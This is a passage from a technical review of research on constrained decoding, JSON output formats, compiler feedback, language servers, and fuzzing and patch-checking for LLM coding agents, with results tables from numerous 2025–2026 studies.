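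In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) ran the same constrainer on the same six models and got the opposite result. They ran each setting ten times, at three temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks tokens. Near 0 it almost always picks the most likely token, and at 1 it samples from its own probabilities. Unconstrained generation produced more correct programs in every setting, though the difference was not significant in two of them. At temperature 0.1, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% of HumanEval problems without the constraint and 72.3% with it.

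The constraint helped some weaker models write code that compiles. At temperature 1, it raised CodeLlama's compilation rate from 85.5% to 92.0%, but the share of correct programs fell slightly. For Qwen at temperature 0.1, even the compilation rate fell, from 98.1% to 90.9%, partly because 3.5% of its constrained programs hit the limit of 1,000 tokens or 300 seconds. None of its unconstrained programs hit that limit.

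Biagiola and colleagues blame the constrainer's incompleteness. They took 4,231 programs that Gemma 2 2B had written without the constraint and that the TypeScript compiler accepted, and ran them through the constrainer. It rejected 982 (23%). One was a function that counts palindromes by calling a helper, isPalindrome, defined further down, which TypeScript allows but the constrainer doesn't. Under the constraint, the model wrote "is" and the constrainer blocked the rest of the name, so the model wrote isNaN instead, an existing function that tests whether something is not a number. The model then defined a helper called isN and never used it. The program had no type errors but was wrong. In other cases, being forced to write isNaN caused the model to repeat the same text until it reached the limit.

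If a sound checker in a propose-and-check loop rejects some right answers, the model mostly just needs more tries. In constrained decoding, the model can't start over and has to continue from what it has already written, even if it gives every permitted continuation a very low probability. At temperature 0.1, the model assigned significantly lower probabilities to constrained programs than to unconstrained ones on an average of 22% of tasks. The probabilities hardly differed where both methods solved the task.

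### A complete constrainer

If incompleteness is the cause, a complete constrainer should do no harm. Nobody has one for TypeScript's types, so Biagiola and colleagues switched to TOML, a simple format for configuration files with a grammar they could cover in full. They then removed features from the grammar one at a time. The table shows the percentage of 100 files that exactly matched the reference answer, averaged over ten runs.

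| Constraint | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 40.3 | 62.5 |
| Complete grammar | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No comments | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No optional spaces anywhere | 33.9 | 29.2 | 15.7 |
| No space before the equals sign | 28.6 | 39.7 | 1.9 |

The complete grammar raised the smallest model's score by 54% in relative terms and the 32B model's by 2.5%, or one percentage point. The largest model gained nothing because it almost never made syntax errors. But forbidding a single optional space, which doesn't affect what a file can express, cut the largest model's score by 97%. Forbidding comments didn't lower it. A restriction seems to lower the score more when the model has a stronger tendency to write what is forbidden.

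This is good evidence that an incomplete constrainer can ruin a capable model's output, but weaker evidence about types, since a configuration file is much simpler than a program.

Another remedy is to train the model to write programs the constrainer accepts. Biagiola and colleagues did this with the group-based reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for R1, giving a reward of 1 to any program the constrainer accepted, whether or not it worked. Qwen's constrained score on HumanEval rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below the 82.0% it reached without the constraint. For Gemma 2 2B, the gap between the constrained and unconstrained scores closed, but mainly because the unconstrained score fell.

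Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TyFLow*, argue that blocking bad tokens doesn't teach a model anything about types. In their example, CodeT5 has to write code that returns the first odd number in a list, and it uses a variable that doesn't exist. A type constraint steers it to a different expression that is well typed but still wrong. In their system, the model builds a program by choosing typing rules one at a time, which also builds a proof that the program's types are correct. They report that this eliminates type errors, for the type rules they implemented, and substantially increases the number of programs that pass all their tests. The method requires training a model on this new representation, so it can't simply be added to an existing LLM.

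### Why the two tests disagree

To estimate what a constrainer for the whole of TypeScript would achieve, Mündler and colleagues let the model write freely first, kept the program if it compiled, and used the constraint only to generate a replacement if it didn't. Biagiola and colleagues constrained every program from the first token. The table compares the two studies' HumanEval scores at temperature 1, the setting they share.

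| Model | 2025: unconstrained | 2025: constrained only after a failure | 2026: unconstrained | 2026: always constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.1 | 30.2 | 28.5 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.6 | 58.3 | 59.2 | 53.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.5 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.6 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 74.7 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.9 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 61.8 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 41.0 | 43.4 | 40.8 | 39.4 |

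The unconstrained scores agree to within three points, so the models and problems were much the same. Only the constrained scores differ, and the different rule is enough to explain why. The 2025 design replaced only programs that didn't compile. Those programs would have failed their tests anyway, so the constraint couldn't lower the score, and the design measured how much it could help. The 2026 design also applied the constraint to programs that were already fine, and it broke some of them.

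Both results can therefore be right. With today's incomplete constrainers, it makes sense to let the model write freely, compile the result, and use the constraint only if compilation fails. We don't know whether the constraint then works better than a second try without it, because neither comparison tested one. The answer probably depends on the language. Mündler and colleagues cite compilation error rates of 40–60% for OCaml and Haskell, two languages with little training data, even for strong models from early 2025. Constraints could help more in these languages than in TypeScript, but someone would first have to build the constrainers.

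### What blocking does to the remaining answers

Even a complete constrainer changes how likely the model is to produce each valid answer. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model writes five digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, so all 32 possible strings are equally likely. The grammar accepts 00000 and all 16 strings that start with 1. Letting the model write freely and discarding the invalid strings would produce each of the 17 valid strings 1/17 of the time. With blocking, the first digit is still 0 half of the time, and only zeros can follow it, so 00000 comes up half of the time.

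The ideal correction would multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model will produce a valid output after writing that token. Computing that chance exactly is infeasible, so Özgü and colleagues train a small model to estimate it from information the constrainer already keeps about its place in the grammar. Averaged over their grammars, this brought the output four to five times closer to the ideal distribution, by a standard measure of distance between distributions, and took at most 25% longer than plain blocking. *AdapTrack* (2025) instead goes back and revises earlier tokens when the constraint has ruled out much of what the model was likely to write.

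The distortion is less damaging than it looks. In the example, each string that starts with 1 keeps its original probability of 1/32. It misses out on the extra share it would have had under fair redistribution, but loses nothing. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove this in general. If Zₜ is the total probability of the tokens allowed at step t, blocking changes the probability of a permitted answer Y from P(Y) to

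P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ).

No Z is greater than 1, so the right answer's probability cannot fall if the constrainer permits that answer. The same is true of whole programs, so a correct program that the constrainer accepts is at least as likely as before. Qwen's ten-point loss must therefore have come from correct programs that the constrainer rejected, or from crashes and time limits.

### JSON and the cost of a format

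Constraining types in this way requires the model's next-token probabilities, which commercial services generally don't reveal in full. Several of them can instead force the model's output to be JSON, a text format in which each piece of data has a named field. Agents use JSON constantly because a harness needs to read tool calls reliably.

Researchers have disagreed about whether such formats make models reason worse since Tam and colleagues reported in 2024 that they do. The company dottxt replied that the comparison was unfair. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effect of asking for a format in the prompt separately from the effect of enforcing it by blocking tokens. It tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic questions in four formats. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing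 it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Structured answers were usually shorter than free ones, and right answers turned into wrong ones most often when the length changed most, which suggests that the format was displacing or disrupting the reasoning.

Scores for two of the newer closed models tested, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, barely fell and sometimes rose. GPT-5.4 nano also did well with JSON, but its mathematics score fell by 59 points when the researchers enforced XML. It filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of an answer.

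*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the reverse pattern for three open-weight models. Asking for JSON made little difference, while enforcing it lowered the scores of Qwen3-8B by 1.2 points, gpt-oss-20b by 4.4 and Llama-3.1-8B by 25.3. The effect varies so much between models that an average is of little use to developers, who have to measure it on the model they use.

Nguyen and colleagues, however, found that enforcement maintained or improved accuracy when the prompt and the expected format stayed the same. The results differ partly because Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as wrong if a program can't extract it from the output, whereas Lee and colleagues look for the right answer even in broken JSON. Lee and colleagues found that enforcement raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. Enforcement would still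 be a large improvement for a harness that can't read broken JSON.

A constraint can also include facts about the answer. Nguyen and colleagues asked models to join the last letters of four names, and allowed only answers with exactly four letters. Such constraints improved results more consistently than enforcing the format alone, with gains of up to 17.4%. But they can't make a model reason. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that small models in particular can produce a wrong answer in a valid format.

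### Reasoning before the format applies

Most proposed remedies let the model reason in ordinary language and constrain only what comes after. Lee and colleagues had models answer freely, then rewrite the answer in the required format in a second call. Accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell significantly in 2. Letting the model think at length before a single structured answer helped in 43 comparisons but hurt in 11. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), the model also writes a free draft first, which stays in its context while it writes the constrained version. On the GSM8K school arithmetic problems, this raised the share of answers that were both correct and valid from 15.2% to 39.0% for a model with one billion parameters.

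A second call roughly doubles the number of tokens. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) avoids this by turning on the constraint partway through a single answer, when the model writes a preset trigger. In later tests by Nguyen and colleagues, this added fewer than 15 tokens.

The order matters for agents too, because a tool call is a structured output. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini solved 34% of hard mathematics problems when the prompt required detailed JSON, 26 points less than when it reasoned freely. When the interface forced it to reply with a function call, it wrote only the arguments, without reasoning first, and solved 10%. GPT-4o-mini is an old model with no separate reasoning phase, so these figures are weak evidence about current agents, but a harness that forces an immediate tool call removes the same opportunity to reason in writing.

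Delaying the constraint also weakens the guarantee. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) applies its rules only after the marker that closes the model's reasoning. If the model runs out of tokens before reaching that marker, the answer is empty, and the harness has to handle that case.

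## Compilers, type checkers and code navigation as tools for coding agents

Most coding agents let the model finish a draft and then run an ordinary compiler or type checker on it, rather than restricting which tokens the model may write. The checker therefore doesn't have to handle half-written programs. The same kind of analysis can also extract information from existing code, such as which line defines a function and which lines call it, which is useful when an agent has to change one function in a project of several hundred thousand lines.

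### What the tools report

*Prompt Less, Infer More* (Oh, Pradel and Oh, 2026) gives the example of a Python function that creates an object with `k = String()` and then calls `k.kind(name)`. The project contains two functions called `kind`, one for text and one for raw bytes, and a text search for "kind" finds both. A program that tracks types infers that `k` is a `String`, so the call must go to the text version and `name` must be text. An LLM can often reach the same conclusion, but only if it has read the relevant lines, which may be in several files.

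Each tool gives the agent different information about the code. A compiler error gives a line and a reason, such as an undeclared name. A type error gives two types that don't fit together. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) shows a Java program in which a model tried to take the remainder of a BigInteger and an ordinary number, which looks like normal arithmetic but isn't allowed in Java. A code editor's language server shows where a name is defined and where it is used.

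### One repair cycle

Suppose a model has to write a C program that breaks a number into its prime factors. It writes only a function that does this. The harness compiles the reply with gcc, a C compiler. Every C program starts from a function called main, and this one has none, so gcc reports an undefined reference to main. The harness sends the model its program and the error message and asks for a corrected version. The model adds a main function that factorises 12 and prints the result. The new version compiles, and the loop ends.

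It ends whether or not the program prints 2, 2, 3. If the function records each prime only once, the program prints 2, 3 and still compiles. A compiler checks only that the text is a valid program, which is a very weak specification.

Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026), in *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, ran this loop on 699 C tasks from Rosetta Code, a public collection of programming problems. They tested 16 models, from 135 million to 70 billion parameters, with up to five attempts per task. The share of programs that compiled rose by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points across the models, compared with a single attempt without the compiler. Llama 3.3 70B went from 92.0% to 99.9%, failing on only one task. Most of the benefit came early. By the third attempt, all but the two smallest models had produced at least 92% of the programs they got to compile within five.

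These gains overstate what the error messages contributed, because the models had five attempts with the compiler and one without it. Formatting probably also explains much of the largest gain, from 18.0% to 97.4% for Qwen 3 4B. That model's first replies had almost no text in common with the reference solutions, and its second attempts changed over 300 lines on average, so many of the first replies can't have contained much usable code. The first prompt asked only for code without a description, but the repair prompt asked for a marked code block, which the harness needed to separate code from commentary.

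A more serious limitation is that Kjellberg and colleagues measured whether programs compiled and how closely they resembled a reference solution, not whether they did the task. Access to the compiler hardly changed the resemblance for most models. The researchers did check the programs for three tasks by hand, 48 written with the compiler and 48 without it. With the compiler, the number of incorrect programs fell from 26 to 14, but the number of correct ones rose only from 12 to 16. The rest compiled but lacked something essential.

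Nogueira and colleagues had tests for their programs and found the same gap between removing an error and solving the problem. They classified 86,726 failures in C, C++, Java and Rust, mostly by small or older models. After feedback on most types of compilation error, the models produced a program that passed every test 12–15% of the time. The rate was 5.3% for undeclared variables and 7.8% for mismatched types. A missing import can be fixed with one extra line, but an undeclared variable may mean that the model failed to account for what the rest of the program does.

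Stronger models make fewer easy mistakes. In the C++ programs, Qwen2.5 14B omitted an import 1,331 times and gpt-oss-120b did so once. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) tested how well full coding agents write test code in Java and Python. Everything the agents delivered compiled, and nearly all of it ran without failing. Their remaining failures came from running out of time. For agents like these, getting code to compile is no longer the main difficulty, at least on tasks of this size.

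### Finding the right function

In a large project, an agent first has to find the code that needs changing. Most agents use grep, a program that lists every line containing a given piece of text. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can instead produce a call graph that shows which functions call which others.

In *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared two agents on 274 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, the set of GitHub problems. Each agent had to name the functions that needed changing, and it succeeded if its first five suggestions included all of them. LocAgent, which navigates a graph of the code, succeeded on 59.5% of tasks. OpenAI's Codex agent, which uses text search, succeeded on 83.2% with the same model and limits. The agents differ in more than their search tools, and the model, GPT-5.1-codex, may suit OpenAI's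 own agent better. So the result shows only that having a graph doesn't make up for an agent's other weaknesses, not that graphs are harmful.

In a pilot with 20 tasks, the researchers then offered an agent a call graph as an optional tool. The agent seldom used it and kept searching with grep, so the researchers wrote the call graph into the files as comments above each function, such as "used by: fetch, lang_stats, update_catalogs". The prompt didn't mention these comments, but the agent finds them in its ordinary searches.

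| Comments added to the code | Success on Lite | Success on Verified | Tool calls per task (Lite) | Input tokens per task (Lite) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 61.9% | 35.3 | 406,000 |
| Calls in both directions, and how files and classes relate | 85.4% | 63.1% | 33.7 | 446,000 |
| The same, plus data flow and configuration | 85.4% | 62.9% | 38.6 | 530,000 |
| Callers only, without the functions called | 82.4% | 63.3% | 55.0 | 566,000 |

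With the basic comments, the agent succeeded on six more of the 274 Lite tasks and used about 10% more input tokens. Its results were also more consistent. When Lin and colleagues ran 50 of the tasks ten times each, the standard deviation of the score between runs fell from about 4.3 points to 2.2 with the comments. To test whether better locations led to better repairs, they took 80 SWE-bench Verified tasks on which the agent had suggested different functions with and without the comments, and gave both sets of suggestions to the same repair agent. It fixed 48 tasks using the suggestions made with the comments and 38 using the others. Those ten extra fixes would raise the score across all 500 Verified tasks by about two points.

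Adding more information didn't help on average. Detailed comments helped the agent solve a few more tasks in which a value passed through several functions, but they also led it to look at widely used helper functions unrelated to the bug. The Verified projects are larger and have more of these helpers, which may be why listing only the callers worked slightly better there.

### Language servers

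In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) connected agents to a language server, which could return a name's definition and uses, a function's callers, or an outline of a file. In one of their examples, a method in the Python library xarray altered the original data when it should have returned a modified copy. Their agent looked up the definition of a method involved, traced the code from there to an inner method that returned the object itself instead of a copy, and fixed the bug in 57 steps. An agent with text search read the file in fragments, ran tests repeatedly and gave up after 91 steps. The two agents used different harnesses, though, and the researchers chose the example to illustrate their tool.

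The average gains were much smaller. On SWE-bench Verified, the language server raised the share of problems solved from 68.4% to 70.4% for MiniMax-M2.1 and from 66.2% to 67.6% for GLM-4.7. Those gains are ten and seven problems out of 500, and could be due to chance. The agents also took 3–6% fewer turns. A 32-billion-parameter model that Song and colleagues trained to use the server solved about as many problems as before, 61.0% against 61.4%, with 24% fewer input tokens, but they acknowledge that some of that reduction came from the extra training itself.

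Xu (2026), in *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, compared a language server with grep more directly, using three Claude models on the Python HTTP library `requests`. In one kind of task the agent had to name the file that needed a fix, and in the other it had to list every call to a function. The study was small, with five or six tasks of each kind and up to three runs per task. The table shows how many more or fewer tokens each model used with the language server than with grep.

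| Model | Naming the file to fix | Listing every call |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +6% | +19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +118% | +12% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −26% | −7% |

Only Haiku, the weakest model, saved tokens with the server. The two stronger models used more, but the server made their lists of calls more accurate. None of the calls Opus listed with the server were wrong, compared with 24% with grep. Both methods missed about a third of the real calls.

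### Why a more precise tool can lose to text search

When both tools were available, the three models used the server for about half of their searches when listing calls, but for only 0–6% when looking for the file to fix. When the task is to find that file, the problem description usually names the relevant function, and grep finds a distinctive name immediately.

The server helps more when names are ambiguous. Xu also tested hono, a web framework whose code reuses common words as function names. When Opus used grep to look for calls to parseAccept, only 7% of its answers were right, and using the server improved them greatly. For decodeBase64, a name that means only one thing, grep was already perfectly precise and the server added nothing. The server helped most in one TypeScript project and least in another, which suggests that its benefit depends more on naming than on the programming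 language.

The format of the tool's output also affects how many files the agent has to read. A typical language server returns only file names and line numbers, so the agent has to open each file to see the code, whereas grep prints the matching line. In a later test on renaming functions, adding a few lines of surrounding code to the server's output cut the number of files the agent read per task from 15.2 to 3.2.

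A precise answer can also be incomplete without any sign of it. The Python language server pyright returned only 1 use of a function until the harness had opened the project's other files, and then it returned 14. An agent that relies on the first answer will miss most of the places it has to change. Python programs can also choose which function to call while they run, and no static tool can reliably list all of those calls.

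For the renaming tasks, the agent had to change a function's name everywhere in the project. It succeeded every time with grep, 67% of the time with the server, and 83% of the time when the server's answers included the surrounding code. One failure recurred in both server versions because the old name also appeared in a comment. A comment isn't a use of the function, so the server was right to omit it, but the rename was still unfinished. (The program would have run anyway, so this failure depends on how strictly one defines a rename.)

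Xu suggests that models may also prefer grep because their training data contains many examples of people using it and few requests to language servers. Even when told to use the language server first, Opus did so for only 4 of its 55 searches, and its success rate fell from 100% to 89%, a difference of two runs out of 18.

Compiler errors avoid this problem because the harness can run the compiler after every edit and show the model the result. Navigation tools usually run only when the agent calls them. The comments that Lin and colleagues added give the agent structural information without a tool call, and for a strong agent they seem more likely to help than another optional tool.

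### Do statically typed languages make agents more reliable?

TypeScript, Java and Rust are statically typed, so a compiler checks types before the program runs. In Python and Ruby, a type mismatch normally appears only when the faulty line runs. If type errors are useful feedback, agents might leave fewer mistakes in code written in statically typed languages. GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* (2025) makes this argument and points to the rapid growth of such languages. That growth reflects developers' choices and isn't evidence that their agents make fewer mistakes.

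A good test would give the same agent the same tasks in one language, with and without type checking, and count the defects that remain. No study discussed here does this on projects large enough to matter. The closest is a small experiment, *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?* (Endoh, 2026), in which a developer of the Ruby language had Claude Code write a simplified version of the version-control program Git in 13 languages. Ruby, Python and JavaScript were the fastest and cheapest, and the statically typed languages took 1.4 to 2.6 times as much time and money. According to a summary on the news site daily.dev, adding a type checker to Python or Ruby made the runs 1.6 to 3.2 times slower. Only three of the 600 runs failed, two in Rust and one in Haskell, both strictly typed languages. With so few failures, the experiment provides evidence about time and money but almost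 none about reliability. The programs were also only about 200 lines long, short enough for a model to keep track of the types without help.

*The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026) controlled for problem difficulty and still found large, consistent differences in token use between Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. One reason was that agents kept writing programs that didn't compile when they used languages they were less proficient in. Comparisons between languages therefore mix the effects of types and training data.

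*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) provides some evidence in favour of types. The study followed one developer on one company project for four weeks with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, then four weeks with the open-weight models GLM-5.1 and 5.2. It counted the commits (saved sets of changes) whose messages contained words such as "fix" or "bug". With Claude, 48.4% of the mainly Python commits were fixes, compared with 41.7% of the mainly TypeScript ones. With GLM, the figures were 86.8% and 63.3%.

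This is one observation with many possible explanations. The Python code ran the servers and the TypeScript code ran the user interface, so the work was different. The team also checked its Python with the type checker mypy, so the code in both languages had type checks. The developer was the first author, and nobody assigned the tasks at random. Peng and colleagues write that neither gap is statistically significant. A simple test on their counts would make the GLM gap highly significant (z ≈ 4.6), but that test assumes independent commits, and one person's successive fixes to the same code aren't independent. The gap is wider with the weaker models, which would be expected if type checks mostly catch mistakes that stronger models don't make, but the study can't establish that.

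### Model strength and task size

Python programmers can get many of the same checks by adding type annotations, which state what each function takes and returns. LLMs can write these annotations, and research on the task offers a rare comparison of one symbolic method across models of very different strength. Oh and colleagues built SALT on top of Aider, an open-source coding assistant. When used alone, Aider calls the LLM for every function, even one that only returns 0. SALT first infers as many types as it can by static analysis, working forwards from the values that callers pass in and backwards from what the function does with them. It then queries the LLM about the function with the most unresolved neighbours in the call graph, uses the answer to infer more types, and repeats.

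The researchers removed the annotations from 12 Python projects and measured how many each system restored correctly.

| Model | Aider alone | With SALT | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 72.0% | 76.8% | 79% fewer input tokens |
| gpt-oss-120b | 82.4% | 84.1% | 73% |
| GLM-4.7 | 84.1% | 85.8% | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 (a tenth of the files) | 92.7% | 93.1% | 75% |

The gain in accuracy shrinks from 4.7 percentage points for the weakest model to 0.4 for the strongest, or six annotations out of 1,606. The saving is about three quarters for every model. It would be smaller against a less wasteful baseline, but static analysis takes over the same work however good the model is.

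Even on a single file, a weak model may need a compiler or type checker to produce a program that runs. A strong model seldom needs that help on a small task. Navigation tools help more in large projects with ambiguous names, but the measured gains for strong agents are a few percentage points at most. A developer should therefore test these tools on the actual project, counting tokens as well as solved tasks, before adding them to an agent.

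## Finding, fixing and ruling out bugs with program analysis

A program that passes the compiler and type checker can still crash or let an attacker in when it receives an input its author didn't expect. *CODE-AUGUR* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) describes such a fault in gpsd, a program that reads data from GPS receivers. gpsd kept a list with room for 184 satellites, but many of its drivers copied the number of visible satellites straight from the incoming data. If that number was too large, the program read past the end of the list. Fuzzers, static analysers and verifiers can all help with a fault like this, but their results mean different things.

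A fuzzer runs the program on many generated inputs. It usually starts from a few valid ones, changes them at random, and keeps any that reach code no earlier input reached. Programmers often build the program with a sanitizer, extra code that stops the program as soon as it misuses memory. If gpsd stops when the fuzzer sends it a message reporting 256 satellites, the fault exists, and anyone can rerun the input to confirm it. A run without crashes proves very little, because fuzzing misses many faults. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) mentions a sixteen-year-old flaw that an AI agent found in the video library FFmpeg, on a line that fuzzers had run more than five million times.

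A static analyser, which examines code without running it, might report that a number from outside the program is used as a list index without being checked. The report may be wrong, because the check may be in code the analyser didn't examine. Investigating such unconfirmed reports takes reviewers a lot of time. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) says that the curl project ended its rewards for bug reports after unconfirmed, AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. General-purpose LLM agents don't necessarily find bugs more reliably than static analysers. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) found that off-the-shelf open models missed most of the real flaws and raised many false alarms.

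A verifier tries to prove that the number of satellites can never exceed 184, whatever the input. If it succeeds, the program doesn't have this kind of fault. If it fails, the program may be faulty, or the proof may be too hard for the verifier.

### What an LLM adds to a fuzzer

When a fuzzer randomly changes a PDF file or a network message, the program being tested usually rejects the result at once. An LLM can read the program's code, work out what input format it accepts, and write a script that generates valid inputs for the fuzzer to vary. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) finds that agents now do such reasoning-heavy parts of fuzzing and leave the rest to conventional software.

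Two studies removed the LLM to measure its contribution. *ToFu* (2026) fuzzed 273 servers that offer tools to LLMs, using an LLM to write starting inputs and choose sanitizers. It flagged 135 or 136 servers with the LLM and 100 without it. With no starting inputs at all, it flagged 93. The LLM's choice of sanitizers mattered because switching on all 74 more than doubled the number of reports, and over 90% of the reports on newly flagged tools were false. *EchoFuzz* (2026), which tests programs that run on blockchains, found 50% more flaws with LLM guidance than with static analysis alone.

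### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest test of such combinations so far was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems worked for about 143 hours without human help, searching for and repairing flaws in real open-source projects. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on LLMs. The organisers had planted most of the 63 known flaws so the models couldn't recall them from training data. An input that proved a flaw existed earned up to two points, and a correct repair earned up to six.

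In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the results with data from the organisers. Many of these researchers belong to the winning team, Team Atlanta. To measure how hard the flaws were to find, the researchers later ran ordinary fuzzers under laboratory conditions, three times, for up to six hours per test program. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws. They found 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have a complicated structure and many of the flaws make a program hang instead of crash.

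Six of the seven finalists each found between 7 and 16 flaws that the fuzzers had missed, for a total of 22 different flaws. Fifteen of these were in tasks that supplied a recent change to the code, which narrowed the search. Triggering others required inputs in a strict format or values that pass a mathematical check.

Zhang and colleagues credit most of this to LLMs. Three of the teams had added little to basic fuzzing except LLMs. Two teams had built a conventional method for steering fuzzers towards changed code, but found no extra flaws with it in those tasks. This is reasonable evidence, but nobody has rerun the systems without the LLMs.

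The ranking is an imperfect measure of the methods because software failures also affected the scores. Team Atlanta came first with 392.8 points, and Trail of Bits came second with 219.4. But Trail of Bits and another strong team almost stopped scoring partway through, probably because one project filled about a terabyte of disk space. A third team lost most of its points for repairs because of a bug in its submission software. The researchers estimate that a system that reliably ran a plain fuzzer and a basic repair agent would have finished in the top three.

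### Repairs that pass every automatic check

After an agent repairs a flaw, automatic checks usually test whether the program compiles, passes the project's tests and no longer crashes on the input that exposed the flaw. Zhang and colleagues gave all 63 flaws to Claude Code and to a minimal agent that only searches the code and writes a patch, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Experts then read every patch that passed these checks and rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 (37.7%) and 26 of the minimal agent's 57 (45.6%).

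Some patches stopped an infinite loop by limiting the number of iterations, without fixing its cause. Another prevented a crash in an image library but gave the edge pixels the wrong colours.

Two of the more accurate finalists got 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. Each finalist repaired a different set of flaws, so the comparison with Claude Code is only rough. But the more accurate systems did more checking, by trying several crashing inputs, fuzzing the repaired program for a few minutes, or having an LLM criticise the patch.

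Newer models write better patches. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (February 2026) repeated the test with ten combinations of agent and model, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. The best repaired about 45 of the 63 flaws correctly, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the earlier test. But about 20% of the best agents' accepted patches were still wrong, as were about 40% of the weakest agent's. The most common mistake was to remove the flaw but change what the program normally does. Having another LLM choose among patches from three agents gave better results than relying on one agent, probably because a clumsy patch is easier to spot next to a clean one.

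Shen, Li and colleagues set a harder test in *PatchBench* (September 2026). They found that about a quarter of agents' patches on an older benchmark were nearly identical to the developers' own, which suggests that the models remembered them. They therefore moved 213 old C and C++ flaws into newer versions of the same projects and rewrote the surrounding code. They also chose flaws whose cause lies outside the functions listed in the crash report.

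For example, the compiler for mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, packs long lists of arguments into a single array. In one case it used the wrong limit and left them unpacked, and another part of the program crashed when it tried to read the array. The developers corrected the limit. An agent instead added a check where the crash occurred, which stopped that crash, but other functions could still crash in the same way.

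To catch such patches, Shen and colleagues used fuzzers to generate related crashing inputs. They also ran harmless inputs on the patched program and compared the results with those of a correctly repaired program. The table shows the percentage of tasks that passed each stage.

| Agent | Stops the original crash | Stops related crashes too | Also keeps normal behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2 | 81.7 | 59.2 |
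| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1 | 81.2 | 58.2 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 56.8 |
| Atlantis (first in the AI Cyber Challenge) | 92.0 | 70.9 | 48.4 |
| Buttercup (second) | 72.3 | 58.2 | 42.7 |
| RoboDuck (third) | 46.5 | 39.9 | 29.6 |

Raising Codex's spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased its score only from 59.2% to 61.5%. A manual review found that 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed the stricter checks still left part of the bug's cause in place.

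The three competition systems did worse than the general-purpose agents when run on the same 2026 models. Their designers had built fixed procedures to make up for the weak planning of earlier models. For example, one component of Atlantis limits every patch to a single function. Such limits hinder a stronger model, much as Sutton's bitter lesson predicts. But this is not evidence against compilers, tests or sanitizers, because the general-purpose agents had those too.

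### How much 2026 models gain from running the program

Shi and colleagues measured the value of feedback more directly. They gave an agent the source code of a real program and asked it to write an input that made the program take a particular branch. They tested agents that could only read the code and agents that could also run a tool reporting how close the input had come to reaching the branch. Across seven Chinese models in Claude Code, the average success rate was 19.3% without the tool and 36.4% with it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 8.3% to 35.0%, while Qwen3.8-Max, the strongest model, rose only from 50% to 55%, a gain of three tasks out of 60.

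These figures probably overstate what a developer would gain. The tool measured progress against the path taken by a hidden input known to work, and a developer looking for a new bug has no such input.

In another part of the study, five models started from the inputs that a fuzzer had collected in 72 hours, by which time it was reaching little new code. They spent 12 hours on each of 11 programs and found 13 different bugs in six of them, so LLM agents can still find bugs after fuzzing has slowed down.

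Fuzzing can also find mistakes in an LLM's reasoning. An agent that decides some code is safe normally moves on, and nobody tests the decision. Code-Augur, a system by Luo and colleagues, makes the agent write the assumption behind that decision as an assertion, a line that stops the program if a stated condition is false. In gpsd, for example, the condition was that the number of satellites is at most 184. A fuzzer then tries to break each assertion. If it succeeds, either the program has a bug or the agent has misunderstood the code and must revise the assertion. Breaking an assertion is often easier than crashing the program, because the wrong number appears well before it does any damage.

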